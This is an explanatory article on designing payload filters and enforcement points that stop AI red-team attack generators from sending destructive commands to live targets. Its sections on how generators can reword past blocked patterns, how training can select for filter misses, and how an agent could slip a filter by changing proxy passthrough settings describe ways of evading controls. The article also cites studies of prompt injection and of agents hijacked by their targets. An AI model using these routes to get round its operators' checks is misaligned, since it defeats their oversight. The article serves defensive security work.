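A parser divides text into its grammatical parts, such as the command, the table and the condition. A rule can then check whether a DELETE statement has its own WHERE clause, regardless of which words appear elsewhere. Prisma's *Built-in* checks for its database library work this way. *ProxQL*, a small package that checks AI agents' database queries, ignores the words DROP TABLE inside a comment, as the database does. A pattern applied to the raw text would block that query.

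hoop.dev offers both approaches. A customer can list forbidden words, write an RE2 pattern or forbid an operation such as drop, delete or truncate. The operation rule goes by the most serious effect of the statement. hoop.dev also warns that someone can evade a pattern rule by rewriting the query, because such a rule can't parse SQL. But parsing doesn't solve everything. `WHERE id IS NOT NULL` is a proper WHERE clause, so a structural check for a missing one passes it just as the pattern does.

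Jeffrey Emanuel and Darin Gordon combine patterns with parsing in *dcg (Destructive Command Guard)*, an open-source program that checks a coding agent's commands before they run. It allows `grep "rm -rf"`, which searches for that text, and blocks `rm -rf /`, which deletes files. It uses patterns for most commands. In the documentation's example, it compares a command with 34 safe patterns, then with the destructive ones, and decides in about 13 microseconds.

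A command can also contain a script in another language, for example a line of Python that deletes a folder. Destructive Command Guard handles these scripts in three steps:

1. A set of regular expressions looks for signs of an embedded script. If there are none, the program skips the other two steps.
2. The program extracts the script, within limits of 1 megabyte, 10,000 lines and 50 milliseconds.
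3. A parser for the script's language builds a tree of its parts, and the rules look for destructive operations in the tree. If the script is itself a list of shell commands, the program checks each one from the beginning.

The third step covers seven languages, including Python, JavaScript and the Unix shell.

By default, the program allows a command that it can't analyse. If the parser fails or runs out of time, the program checks the command against a shorter list of patterns for the most dangerous operations, and runs it if none of them matches. If any stage of the analysis is still running after 200 milliseconds, the program allows the command and logs a warning. The reason given in its documentation is that "a blocked legitimate command is more disruptive than a missed dangerous one". That may be true for a developer who can restore yesterday's files, but for a red team attacking somebody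 else's shop, missing a dangerous command is worse. A red team that borrows the program should set it to block commands when the analysis of an embedded script fails, and check what happens at the 200-millisecond limit.

A payload filter also can't ignore everything the local machine treats as data, because another machine may run some of it as a command. If an agent runs `curl`, a tool for sending web requests, with a DROP statement in the address, the statement is data to the agent's own machine but becomes a command when it reaches the shop's database.

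SQL injection payloads are also hard to parse because they are usually fragments of statements. A payload may begin with a quotation mark that closes a string in the shop's own code, and it makes grammatical sense only once the shop has added the rest. hoop.dev and Prisma check complete statements on their way to the database, whereas the red team's filter receives only what the attacker typed. A parser therefore suits the shell commands that a generator runs over a remote login, because these are complete, but patterns on normalised text are more practical for injected SQL.

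### Patterns for AI targets

A payload for an AI application may be ordinary English, with nothing for the SQL and shell rules to match. But some harms depend on a specific string. For example, a planted product review that makes a shop's agent email out a customer's order details has to include the recipient's address. If that address belongs to a real stranger, a successful test causes a data breach.

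*SafetyFilter* has patterns for some of these strings in its output filter, which masks personal data in the target's replies before the agent sees them. The patterns cover email addresses, payment-card numbers and Japanese phone and identity numbers. The documentation also shows a custom rule for API keys, the passwords that programs use with online services. The rule, `sk-[a-zA-Z0-9]{32,}`, matches "sk-" followed by at least 32 letters or digits. A team can apply the same patterns to outgoing payloads.

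A pattern can check the form of a card number or an API key, but not whether it works. *SafetyFilter* also runs unbroken card numbers through the Luhn check, a calculation on the digits that nine out of ten random numbers fail. The fake card numbers that payment companies publish for testing still pass, because the shop's software has to accept them as valid. The API-key rule matches cancelled keys as well as working ones, and it misses keys with more than one hyphen, which some providers now issue.

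It is easier to check for values that the team knows are safe. Internet standards reserve `example.com` and all names ending in `.test` or `.invalid` for purposes like this, so no member of the public has a mailbox there. The filter extracts every email address from the payload, passes those at reserved domains or the red team's own, and blocks the rest. It should compare the whole domain, because a longer name that belongs to someone else can also start with `example.com`. If the tester needs to see the email arrive, the recipient should be a mailbox that the team controls. The same check works for web addresses.

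For keys and code, the team can use inert markers, which are made-up strings that do nothing. A fake key might begin `REDTEAM-FAKE`, and the filter can block anything that looks like a key but lacks the marker. Working malicious code has no common form, so patterns will recognise only known samples, but tests seldom need working malicious code. A script that writes an agreed phrase to a temporary file is enough to show that a coding agent will run a script from a planted file. The filter can block any script that does not match one of the team's approved copies.

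This makes the test less realistic. The generator can't invent new scripts, and a target that screens for malicious code may let a harmless script through when it would have stopped a dangerous one. The team learns whether the agent runs planted scripts, but little about how well the target screens them.

### Blocklists and allowlists on the same task

The rules for safe addresses and scripts are allowlists. OWASP requires a similar list of permitted actions under SC-020, a "must" in the first tier of its standard. OWASP's guide recommends keeping that list in a version-controlled file, which the software around the model checks before it runs any tool. Each entry names the tool, its parameter limits and its risk level. The model's instructions may refer to the list but must not define it.

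protoPen's *Security Model* describes a security-testing agent that has both kinds of list for its shell commands. The blocklist has 23 names, including `rm`, `dd` and `shutdown`. The allowlist has 31, including `curl`, `wget` and sqlmap. No name appears on both, and protoPen rejects any command that isn't on the allowlist, so the blocklist seems to add nothing to it. It might still help if somebody later put `dd` on the allowlist by mistake.

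This table compares the lists on the same task, which is to stop an agent from deleting the shop's files or data. The first two kinds of list take their names from protoPen, and the third adds limits on what each tool may do.

| What the agent tries | Blocklist of names | Allowlist of names | Allowlist with parameter limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| `rm -rf` on the shop's files | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it |
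| A Python script that deletes the same files | Passes it | Stops it | Stops it |
| `curl` to the web address that clears the catalogue | Passes it | Passes it | Stops it, if the limits name the permitted pages |
| `curl` with `DROP TABLE customers;` for the search page | Passes it | Passes it | Passes it |

The allowlist of tool names blocks the Python script even if nobody foresaw it, because Python isn't on the list. But it doesn't restrict what `curl` does, because allowing a tool by name allows everything the tool can do. protoPen's list also includes sqlmap, which can run database statements the user chooses. OWASP's guide likewise says that permission to use `curl` without a list of permitted destinations "is not a meaningful constraint". It also warns against giving the agent a general shell tool that accepts any command, because the allowlist then permits whatever the model writes.

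Parameter limits can restrict an assistant to specific subcommands. For an assistant that manages Kubernetes, a system for running software across many servers, sysdesign-wiki suggests permitting only subcommands that read information, such as `kubectl get` and `kubectl logs`. The assistant's account should have the same restrictions, so that the servers refuse a forbidden action even if the command check fails.

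Limits of this kind don't help with an attack on the search page. The request that deletes the customer table and the one that reads the database's version use the same tool, page and parameter, so the filter has to distinguish them by the text in the search box.

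## Placing the filter so that every payload passes through it

Even a perfect rule against `DROP TABLE` won't protect the shop if the payload takes a route that the filter doesn't cover. Attack generators tend to have several routes: a web-request tool, a command line, and any script the agent writes that opens its own connection. The Cloud Security Alliance calls for a blocklist that the agent cannot bypass, which depends on where the filter is placed as well as on its rules.

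### Four positions

| Position of the check | What it can read | How a payload can skip it by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction in the generator's prompt | The objective, the plan and the target's earlier replies | The model drops or reinterprets the instruction |
| A check in the generator's code | The original payload, before any transform | A new attack module, or a script the agent writes, sends without calling the check |
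| A check before each tool runs | The tool's name and inputs, such as a command | A setting exempts the tool, or an approved script creates payloads later |
| A proxy on the only network route to the target | The request as it will arrive, after every transform | A program connects directly, or the proxy forwards traffic it can't read |

The prompt covers the most information but provides the weakest enforcement, because an instruction there is only a behavioural control. Sprocket Security recommends structural controls, which run as code outside the model, for actions that are high-risk and need no judgement, are irreversible, or would have severe consequences if wrongly allowed. Deleting the customer table meets all three conditions. Behavioural controls are for limits that are hard to express in code, such as "stop once you have proved the weakness".

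In Sprocket Security's maturity model, a system that relies mainly on behavioural controls is fit only for supervised testing. The next level requires code that checks each operation before it runs. The firm built the model from its own experience and acknowledges that nobody has yet validated it across several vendors.

A check in the generator's code can be a structural or a behavioural control. If one fixed program sends every payload and always runs the check first, the control is structural. Dreadnode's agent writes a new Python script for each attack. If that script is supposed to call the check before sending, the control is behavioural, because it depends on the model including the call each time.

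The third position is in the harness, the software that runs the model and carries out its tool calls. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a check in the company's coding agent, using a classifier instead of patterns. Users often set up rules that always allow certain tools. When auto mode starts, it drops the rules known to let the agent run arbitrary code, such as blanket permission to use the shell or Python. Otherwise, the most dangerous commands would never reach the check. Anthropic says its list of such rules is bound to be incomplete, so a red team should look for exemptions in its own settings too.

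Anthropic's classifier checks the contents of a script as well as the command that starts it. But in a strategy such as Tree of Attacks with Pruning, the script gets new prompts from a second model while it runs, so those prompts don't exist yet when the classifier checks the script. In the Llama Scout run, a check at this point could have covered the agent's scripts but not the thousands of trials that followed.

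A proxy inspects each payload last, which makes it the best backstop for web traffic. Cloudflare's *The Agent Access Model* places enforcement both in the harness and at the network layer. In *AI Pentesting*, Shah gives a practical reason to enforce at the network layer, which is that agents told to test a staging site sometimes follow its links to production. Shah writes for Aikido, which sells AI penetration testing, and the example concerns scope, but an agent that follows such a link can also send a destructive payload to production.

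### Making the proxy the only route

The usual way to send a program's traffic through a proxy is to put the proxy's address in the `HTTP_PROXY` setting. The quick-start guide for yorishiro-proxy does this, and so does Apache Magpie's *egress-gateway*, which blocks connections to hosts that aren't on an allowlist. But programs don't have to use the setting, and one that doesn't will connect straight to the target without the proxy recording it.

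A firewall solves this by blocking every connection from the generator's machine except those to the proxy. A program that ignores the proxy setting then fails to connect, and the tester notices.

The generator may need one exception to reach the company that hosts its own language model. If the red team is testing a model from the same company, payloads can reach the target unfiltered through that exception. Sending traffic to both models through the proxy is safer.

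The proxy must also be able to read the traffic. Most web traffic is encrypted with a protocol called TLS, so the proxy has to decrypt each request, check it and encrypt it again. yorishiro-proxy's *Config file* describes a passthrough list of hosts whose traffic the proxy forwards without decrypting, and a forwarding mode that passes raw bytes from a local port to another server, such as a database. *SafetyFilter* inspects web requests, so it may not cover a `DROP TABLE` sent over a raw database connection.

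Commands that a generator runs over SSH are encrypted all the way to the target, so a web proxy can't read them. The check has to run in the harness, where the command is still plain text.

### Five ways to send a payload

Inside yorishiro-proxy the agent can send traffic in several ways, and each needs its own *enforcement point*, a place in the software where the filter checks a payload before it leaves. The documentation for *SafetyFilter* lists five:

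- Resending replays a recorded request with the agent's changes. The filter checks the changed address, headers and body.
- Raw resending transmits exactly the bytes that the agent supplies, even if they don't form a valid web request. The filter checks those bytes.
- Fuzzing sends many variants of one request. The filter checks the template at the start and then every variant.
- A macro sends a series of requests, in which later ones can include values taken from earlier replies. The filter checks each request before it goes out.
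- A modified intercept is a request that the proxy holds while the agent edits it. The filter checks the edited version before the proxy forwards it.

The timing of the check matters most for intercepted requests and macros. If the proxy checked an intercepted request only on arrival, the agent could add a destructive statement afterwards. A macro's later requests can't be checked at the start because they include text from replies that the target hasn't sent yet.

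The list may not cover everything the proxy can send. yorishiro-proxy's *Resender* describes a `tcp_replay` action that repeats the messages of a recorded raw connection and isn't among the five. yorishiro-proxy's *intercept* describes a raw mode in which the agent's bytes replace the whole request and the proxy ignores edits to individual fields. For modified intercepts, the *SafetyFilter* list includes only the body, address and headers. If the filter checked the ignored fields, it would approve text that the proxy never sends.

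According to yorishiro-proxy's *Hook function reference*, a plugin can change a request just before the proxy sends it, but the published order of steps doesn't include *SafetyFilter*. If the filter runs before the plugin, the plugin could change a payload that the filter has already approved.

A team can use these gaps in the documentation to choose which routes to test, but the gaps don't prove that a payload can get out unchecked. The team should repeat the tests after each update because the software is still in beta.

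### Templates and expanded payloads

In yorishiro-proxy's *Fuzzer*, the agent takes a recorded request as a template, marks positions in it and supplies a list of values to insert. A destructive statement may exist only after the tool has inserted the values into the template.

Suppose the template puts `[verb] TABLE customers;` in the shop's search box, and the agent supplies the verbs `CHECK` and `DROP`. `CHECK` makes some databases look for errors in a table, and `DROP` deletes the table. Of the two finished payloads, the DROP rule matches only `DROP TABLE customers;`. It doesn't match the template or the word `DROP` alone.

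The number of combinations also grows quickly. Two positions with 30 values each produce 900 variants, close to the limit of 1,000 per call to yorishiro-proxy's *fuzz_http*. An operator can read all 60 values without seeing any of the 900 requests built from them.

If the template's fixed text contains a deletion, every variant will too, so checking the template at the start lets the tool refuse the whole run. The newer *fuzz_http* documentation describes only the check on each variant, after the tool has inserted the values and before it connects. If the filter blocks a variant, the tool records an error and continues with the next. Checking each variant is enough for safety, since every variant includes the template's fixed text. But without the early check, one bad template could fill the log with 900 nearly identical errors.

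### Checking both sides of a transformation

A generator that encodes or translates its own attacks needs a check before the transformation as well as at the exit:

original text → **first check** → transformation → **exit check** → live target

Suppose the shop's AI assistant can cancel orders, and the generator drafts a message in English telling it to cancel all of them. An English rule can match that draft. If the generator then translates the message into Zulu, the rule won't match it at the exit, so only the first check, before translation, can stop it.

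The exit check is still necessary because a language model that rewrites a prompt as role-play may add a harmful demand. It is also the only check on payloads that skipped the first one. If the generator rewrites a prompt with a model and then encodes it in Base64, a third check between the two steps can scan the rewritten text before it is encoded.

The red team should supply the transforms as functions that run the first check automatically. If the agent writes its own translation code, the original text may never leave the script and so never reach the filter.

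The two checks also need to share a record, or nobody can tell which original produced the payload at the exit. One way to link them works like this:

1. The first check saves the original text and its decision under a new ID.
2. After the last transform, the red team's code adds a hash of the result to that record. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from the text, and changing even one character gives a different hash.
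3. The exit check extracts the payload from the request, undoes the ordinary web encoding, calculates the hash and looks for an approved record that contains it.
4. If it finds one, it copies the ID into its own record and applies its rules. If not, it blocks the payload.

The hash prevents the generator from mistakenly reusing an approved ID for a new payload, which could happen if it attached only an ID to each payload. The hash can't show that a translation is faithful, which is another reason to keep the agent from writing the transforms.

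yorishiro-proxy links its fuzzing records more simply. Each row of results from yorishiro-proxy contains the inserted values and the ID of the recorded traffic, so a reviewer can go from one to the other.

### Settings the agent must not change

In the yorishiro-proxy security model, a person writes the filter's rules in a configuration file, and nobody can change them while the proxy is running. The agent can read these rules, and it can tighten some other limits, such as the list of permitted hosts, but can't loosen those limits beyond what the person set.

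An agent could still bypass the filter without changing its rules. The yorishiro-proxy tools include `configure`, which can change the passthrough list during a test, and the documentation doesn't include that list among the settings reserved for the human operator. If decryption caused certificate errors, an agent might add the shop to the list to fix them, and the proxy would then forward the shop's traffic without decrypting it. The red team should withhold `configure` from the agent and run the proxy under a separate account, or preferably on a separate machine, so that the agent can't edit the configuration file and restart the proxy.

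By default, the filter is off unless the configuration enables it, and the proxy permits every destination unless someone has set scope rules. A launch script can query the proxy for the filter's status and exit before starting the test if the filter is off.

### When the filter cannot decide

A payload filter for a live target should *fail closed*, meaning it sends nothing when it breaks or can't reach a decision. General-purpose tools often do the opposite, as Destructive Command Guard does by default.

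yorishiro-proxy's *Plugin system overview* describes a fail-open default for plugins: if one crashes, the proxy skips it and carries on. A team that writes its own payload check as a plugin must change the setting from `skip` to `abort`. Even then, the only plugin stage that can deliberately drop a request comes before the interception and transformation stages, so the request can change after passing the check.

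Firma's *The enforcement pipeline* describes a system that denies any protected request it can't classify. It can forward requests outside the protected set without further checks, so its safety depends on how complete that set is. For a payload filter, every request to the live target should count as protected.

A payload filter should refuse to start if its rules file is missing or a pattern is invalid, which catches these faults before the test begins. hoop.dev has a similar check. It lets a rule pass its findings to a separate service for a decision, but the gateway refuses to start if nobody has configured that service.

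The filter should also block a payload when the check times out, as hoop.dev's gateway does. It should record timeouts separately from rule matches, because repeated timeouts point to a slow pattern or an overloaded machine, while repeated matches point to the generator.

A size limit meant to save inspection time can let oversized content through unchecked. Apache Traffic Server's *Filter Body Plugin* lets an operator set a maximum length for inspection, and it doesn't inspect bodies longer than that. On a red team's filter, such a limit would let a destructive statement through if enough padding surrounded it. The filter should block anything too large to inspect. Its limit should also match what the generator can produce. *fuzz_http* accepts up to 32 positions of 1 mebibyte each, so a filter that can inspect only 1 mebibyte could block many legitimate tests of oversized input.

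The filter must also receive the whole request before forwarding any of it. If it forwards each part as it arrives, it will already have sent the beginning by the time it finds a match near the end.

Log-only mode makes the filter fail open on purpose. In yorishiro-proxy's configuration file, a single setting chooses between blocking and logging for all input rules, and the documented fields for individual rules don't include such a setting. A team that switched to log-only to try out a rule for "refund" might therefore also stop blocking `DROP TABLE`. This is another reason to try new rules on a staging copy first.

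### What a block record contains

When *SafetyFilter* blocks a request, its reply gives the rule's ID and name and the place in the request where the match occurred. This is enough to find the rule, but a reviewer who has to decide whether the block was right needs more context. A fuller record might look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Time and test ID | 14:02:31, shop test 7 |
| Objective | Prove SQL injection in product search |
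| Destination | The shop's search page |
| Enforcement point | Exit check, fuzzing tool |
| Reason | Rule match (other values: timeout, too large, filter error) |
| Rule and version | DROP rule, version 12 |
| Place of the match | Search field, after one round of decoding |
| Payload | Exact text, with a link to the original if a transform changed it |
| Outcome | Not sent |
| Message to the generator | "Would delete data" |

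The outcome needs its own field because a recorded request may never have gone out. According to yorishiro-proxy's *Architecture*, the proxy records a request before contacting the target so that it keeps a copy if the connection fails. A count of attacks based on those recordings alone could include some that the target never received.

The audit record shouldn't store passwords. Firma removes login headers and cookies from a request before creating its record. The team should also restrict who can read the payloads, which may contain customer data from the target's earlier replies.

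Sprocket Security wants recording done in the infrastructure, where the agent can't disable it. In yorishiro-proxy, the agent's `manage` tool can delete recorded traffic, so the team should copy the block records somewhere the agent can't reach.

### What the generator is told after a block

When the filter blocks a payload, returning a short explanation to the generator can improve the test. If the explanation is that the payload would delete data, the generator can try a version query instead. After a generic error, it may treat the search box as not vulnerable or the shop as down.

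Anthropic sends the agent the reason for a denial and tells it to look for a safer approach rather than work around the block. *ToolSafe*, by Mou, Xue and colleagues, also combines checks on individual tool calls with feedback to the agent.

Explaining why the filter blocked a payload can also help an attack generator evade the filter. The generator revises failed attempts and has a catalogue of ways to reword them, so if it learns which words matched, it can find a wording that passes the filter and still deletes the table. If the scorer treats a blocked payload as a low-scoring attack, the generator's ordinary loop will start searching for one that gets through, even if it wasn't designed to evade the filter.

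The best compromise is a message that names the harm and suggests a harmless proof, without revealing the pattern or the matched text. For example, it might read "Not sent: this would delete data. Use a query that only reads the database version." yorishiro-proxy reveals more, because it returns the location of the match and lets the agent look up the rules. A red team can put code between the proxy and the agent to shorten the reply, and deny the agent access to the rules. The generator's code should also keep blocked payloads away from the scorer, so that the loop doesn't treat the filter as part of the target.

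Even a vague message reveals something if the generator can try often enough, so the number of attempts needs a limit. Claude Code's auto mode stops the model and asks a person to step in after 3 consecutive denials or 20 in total in a session. If the agent is running without a user interface, the process ends instead. The limit on the total is needed because an agent that alternates between blocked and harmless actions never reaches 3 denials in a row.

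Anthropic chose those numbers for a coding assistant, and a red team would have to adapt them. If a filter wrongly blocked one payload in 200, a generator would reach 20 blocks after about 4,000 payloads, roughly halfway through a run the size of Dreadnode's. A single fuzzing call could reach the limit within seconds. Counting the blocks from one fuzzing call as a single denial would avoid this. A separate limit of 3 blocks for the same rule and objective would catch a generator that keeps rewording the same deletion. The counts should cover every agent in the test, or a new sub-agent could start from zero.

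The reviewer called in needs to see the series of blocked payloads, not just the latest one. Anthropic found that users accept 93% of its ordinary permission prompts, and a reviewer who sees only the third rewording of a deletion may well approve it too.

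## What pattern matching misses and why

A pattern rule gives only a rough indication of a payload's harm because it checks the text, and the harm depends on what the target does with that text. `DROP TABLE customers;` deletes a table if an online shop's database runs it, but does nothing if the shop displays it in a product review. *One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) describes the same limit for shell commands, where a rule matches what a command looks like but the command's effect is known only when it runs.

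When someone calls a blocklist impossible to bypass, they may mean that the agent can't switch it off or that the list covers every harmful payload. A filter with an empty list could be impossible to switch off and still let everything through. The two claims need different evidence, because the first depends on where the filter runs and the second on what the people who wrote the list thought to include.

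Most gaps in coverage come about in one of six ways.

### The same content in another form

A rule that matches "12" misses "twelve", "XII" and "a dozen". Normalisation helps with the forms the team knows about, but the target may accept others.

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) reports a gap in the security audit of OpenClaw, a popular open-source AI assistant. The audit checks add-on code for a risky function call, but its rule matched the call in one layout and missed every other valid way of writing it. A programmer with different formatting habits would get past such a rule by accident.

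### Another command with the same effect

Operating systems offer many ways to do the same thing. Programs for copying, archiving or synchronising files can often delete them too, so a rule that matches only the usual deletion command misses deletions made with these programs.

Chen and Lin measured how often real blocklists leave such gaps. They collected 1,709 blocklists, with 13,332 rules in all, from GitHub projects that use the coding agents Claude Code, Codex or OpenCode. A language model read the documentation for the commands on a standard Linux installation and proposed ways to make each one perform any of seven file operations, such as reading or deleting a file. The researchers' software ran each proposal in a sandbox and kept the ones that worked.

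The researchers counted a list as incomplete for an operation if it blocked one command that performed the operation but left another available. Depending on the operation, 69.0% to 98.6% of the lists were incomplete. To block every command they found, a list needed on average 54 more entries for deletion and 217 more for reading a file. The true numbers are probably higher, since the model may have overlooked some commands.

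Chen and Lin found two main causes of these gaps. People who write filter lists tend to forget less popular commands, although popularity made little difference for deletion. They also leave out commands that do several jobs, presumably because people need them for harmless work. The harmful uses were seldom obscure: of the commands whose entry in a popular set of short help pages mentions the operation, 40.1% were confirmed gaps, compared with 5.7% of the rest. A team could therefore find many of the gaps in its own list by spending an afternoon reading the help pages.

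An incomplete list may still stop most of what an agent sends. The study counted a gap wherever an alternative existed and didn't measure how often agents would use it. It also covered only files. SQL has far fewer commands than an operating system, so a list of destructive database statements may have fewer gaps. But many databases let developers save a routine under any name, and a call to that routine can delete data without naming the operation.

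### A harmless command aimed at the wrong object

Suppose a tester finds that the shop lets any customer cancel any order. A request to cancel order 1001 is a good proof payload if the tester placed that order, but it does harm if a real customer did. A rule can distinguish the two cases only if the team has given it a list of test orders.

*CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker for shell commands that matches patterns and also works out which file or folder a command refers to. It treats writing to a system file as riskier than reading one. When the researchers switched off this analysis of files and folders, the share of dangerous commands that the checker caught fell from 75.9% to 52.7%.

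Their checker can look up a file's real location because it runs on the machine it protects. A red team's filter usually runs somewhere else. If a payload names a folder on the shop's server, the filter can't check whether that name is a link to the folder holding the order records.

### Harm assembled over several steps

One message asks a warehouse worker to label box A "rubbish". A later message asks the worker to throw out the rubbish. Neither message mentions destroying the contents of box A, but the worker destroys them by following both.

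Liu and colleagues treat such sequences as outside their checker's scope because it evaluates each command separately. In their example, an agent downloads a file, makes it executable and then runs it. Each command still has to pass the checker, but the last one may contain only the file's name.

The steps of an attack can be days apart if the target keeps a memory between sessions. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2026) describes attacks in which an AI agent retrieves planted information from its memory and combines it with a harmless prompt to form a dangerous plan. A filter could pass the planted information in one session and the harmless prompt in another, and both decisions would look correct in the log.

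Keeping a record of earlier payloads reveals some of these sequences, but the team then needs rules for combinations. A set of 100 different payloads, each acceptable alone, can form 10,000 sequences of two and a million of three.

### Harm through volume

Asking the shop's chatbot when a parcel will arrive is harmless, but asking 100,000 times may overload the chatbot or run up a large bill with the company that hosts its model. Like other kinds of overload, this calls for a rate limit instead of a pattern rule.

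With a language model, the volume can also be in the reply. Wibowo and Polyzos discuss attacks that exhaust a model's resources by making it produce very long answers, although they say that safety training and length limits constrain the simpler versions. Capping the number of requests won't prevent these attacks, so the team should also monitor the length and cost of replies.

### Requests in ordinary language

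"Please remove the customers who are no longer with us" could lead a shop's AI assistant to delete thousands of accounts. The sentence contains no database command, and a person could phrase the request in many other ways.

Pirch and colleagues explain that a language model receives instructions and data in the same stream of text and can't reliably separate them. Whether a sentence in a product review works as an opinion or as an order therefore depends on the model that reads it. Even with one assistant, the same payload might do nothing in one run and trigger an email in another. Pirch and colleagues point out that the same written guide to a task can lead an agent to use different tools, depending on the model, the task and the surrounding text.

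They also tested whether someone chatting with an AI assistant could use it to send messages to other people without authorisation. At least one of up to three attempts worked against each of the four assistants in the study. A rule would have had little to match, since sending messages is part of an assistant's ordinary work. Rules can still check fixed details such as a recipient's address, but they can't cover the request itself.

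### Why no list can be complete

Some of these gaps would remain even if the team had unlimited time to add rules. Suppose somebody claims to have a checker that can read any program and always say correctly whether running it would delete the customer table. A critic could then write a program that does the following:

1. It runs a copy of the checker on the program's own text.
2. If the answer is "deletes the table", it stops without doing anything.
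3. If the answer is "harmless", it deletes the table.

Either answer is wrong, so the checker can't exist. Alan Turing used a version of this argument in 1936 to show that no general method can determine whether any given program will finish. The argument also applies to a list of patterns, which is one kind of checker. A list can avoid all misses by blocking everything, but then it also blocks every harmless program.

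The argument is about all possible programs, so it doesn't prevent anyone from knowing what a particular command does. `DROP TABLE customers;` deletes the `customers` table if the database has one and the account running the command has permission to drop it. A rule for that statement is useful even if the team can't predict what an arbitrary Python script will do.

A list can even be complete if the team restricts what the generator may send. If the generator has to choose from 12 fixed commands, of which 3 are destructive, a list of those 3 covers every destructive command. The generator loses much of its ability to find unexpected weaknesses, but this may be a worthwhile trade-off for the most fragile parts of a live system.

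In practice, teams will run into ordinary omissions long before they reach Turing's limit. Most of the gaps Chen and Lin found were documented uses of existing commands, which somebody could have added to the list.

### Accidental and selected misses

An accidental miss happens when a generator writes a destructive payload in a form that no rule covers, without having tried other forms first. Rules have a good chance of catching such a generator's payloads if it repeats forms common in manuals and published attacks, because rule writers know those forms too.

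A selected miss happens when some process keeps the payloads that get through and discards the rest. Suppose a rule catches 95% of the ways in which a generator might write a deletion. If the generator makes one attempt, the chance of a miss is 5%. If it rewrites the deletion after every block, and each attempt has an independent 5% chance, the chance that at least one of n attempts gets through is:

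1 − 0.95ⁿ

This comes to 14% after 3 attempts and 64% after 20. A generator that keeps making small changes to the same blocked wording will do worse than the formula predicts, and one that learns from each block will do better. The figures support a low limit on repeated blocks for the same objective.

Training can weaken a filter more than retrying does. Suppose developers train a generator by rewarding payloads that reach the target and achieve the objective. If the filter blocks 95 of 100 deletions, the training makes the wordings of the other 5 more likely. After enough rounds, most of the generator's deletions may use wordings that the filter misses. The rule's catch rate on this generator could fall from 95% to almost nothing, even though nobody has changed the rule.

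Developers can reduce the problem by training on disposable copies of a target and checking for damage after each attack. They can then penalise every deletion, including those whose commands the filter doesn't recognise.

### How pattern filters perform in tests

Web application firewalls provide some evidence, because many of them use pattern rules. *Protecting Web Applications using a Multimodal AI-based System* (2026) includes a test of ModSecurity, a widely used firewall, with the OWASP Core Rule Set at its default strictness. Burp, a security scanner, sent 901 malicious SQL injection inputs to a web application called bWAPP, and the firewall failed to detect 109 of them (12.1%). The result covers only attacks, so it gives no false-block rate.

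*Rethinking Web Application Firewalls* (Brandner, 2026) puts the size of the Core Rule Set at about 700 rules. A firewall has a broader task than a payload filter, because it should stop a harmless version query as well as a deletion. The 12.1% miss rate is therefore not an estimate for a payload filter, but it shows that a large, well-maintained rule set can miss about one in eight of a scanner's attacks.

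*WAPP* (2026) tested the Core Rule Set with payloads chosen to get past it. The rules blocked the standard forms of several attacks, including SQL injection, but 5 of the 11 variants tried next got through. This isn't a miss rate for ordinary traffic, because the payloads were few and all picked as likely misses. It does show that someone looking for a gap may not have to search much to find one.

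A team can often write a rule for a missed payload once it has seen it. *GenXSS* (2025) describes new firewall rules for 174 payloads that had got past ModSecurity. The payloads used cross-site scripting, which plants code in a web page so that it runs in other visitors' browsers. Fifteen new rules blocked 150 of the 174 payloads and none of 800 normal samples. But the researchers had written the rules from those same payloads, so the result is weak evidence of how well the rules would block new ones.

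*Enhanced Web Payload Classification Using WAMM* (2025) similarly reports that firewalls and intrusion detectors with fixed rules do well against known attacks, struggle with new ones and usually need extensive tuning to keep false blocks down. A company that often updates its own software, as most live shops do, has to keep repeating that tuning because a new page or form can make an old rule too broad.

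The closest test to a short payload filter comes from Liu and colleagues. For comparison with their own checker, they wrote a simple filter of 22 regular expressions, twice as many rules as *SafetyFilter* has. They tested it on five sets of shell commands:

| Source of the dangerous commands | Dangerous commands let through | Safe commands blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Collections of known attack techniques | 182 of 220 (83%) | 0 of 329 |
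| Misuse of standard Unix tools | 45 of 69 (65%) | 0 of 69 |
| Dangerous commands in disguised forms | 152 of 250 (61%) | 1 of 250 |
| Published exploit scripts | 37 of 123 (30%) | 2 of 123 |
| A language model asked to do harmful things | 551 of 600 (92%) | None tested |

(For the middle three sets, the paper gives a combined score and a false-block rate, from which the counts in the table follow.)

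The filter did best on the exploit scripts, where its combined score beat that of every other method in the study, including several that used language models. Liu and colleagues explain that these scripts repeat the same destructive phrases, which simple matching catches well. One of their examples is a command that deletes a temporary file, so the filter may sometimes have matched a script's cleanup rather than the attack itself.

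The 83% in the top row makes the filter look worse at its intended task than it was. Its rules covered destruction and data theft, but the test set also included techniques that the rules' author had chosen to leave out, such as making a program restart automatically after someone removes it.

The bottom row is more worrying. It covers 600 commands that a coding model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, wrote in response to prompts asking for harmful actions. When the researchers ran them in a sandbox, 449 ran successfully without a filter and 436 with it. The filter blocked 49 commands, but 36 of those would have failed anyway.

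This result weakens the assumption that a language model will stick to common forms. The assumption may still hold for deletions, because the prompts asked for many kinds of harm and the 22 rules covered only some of them. A generator that aims for proof payloads and occasionally goes too far might also behave differently from a model told to do damage. A red team can find out whether the assumption holds for its own generator only by testing the filter on that generator's output.

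More elaborate rules help. The version of Liu and colleagues' checker that uses no language model combines 139 patterns with checks on what each command does and which files it affects. It let through 53 of the 220 dangerous commands in the top row and blocked 6 of the 329 safe ones. With this checker, 224 of the model's 600 commands ran successfully, about half as many as without a filter.

The improvement came with more false blocks. On the three sets in the middle of the table, the checker blocked 9% to 16% of the safe commands, compared with less than 2% for the simple filter. Some of those safe commands were chosen for the test because they look dangerous, so the rate in ordinary use may be lower.

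### When the target hijacks the agent

A filter also misses payloads that never reach it. An attack generator reads the target's replies and may run files it finds on the target, so somebody who controls the target can attack the testers. *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues, 2026) examines this risk in 12 open-source penetration-testing agents. The researchers work at Cracken, which sells its own security-testing platform.

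The researchers tested ten of the agents with six language models and three honeypots, which are decoy systems used to study or trap attackers. They ran each combination once, for a total of 180 runs. In 176 of them (97.8%), the agent ran the researchers' code on its own side of the connection. The only exceptions were four runs in which the model refused to begin the penetration test.

To run so many trials, the researchers rebuilt the ten agents' instructions and main tools in a shared framework. The trials therefore tested close copies rather than the original software, though the researchers also checked attacks by hand.

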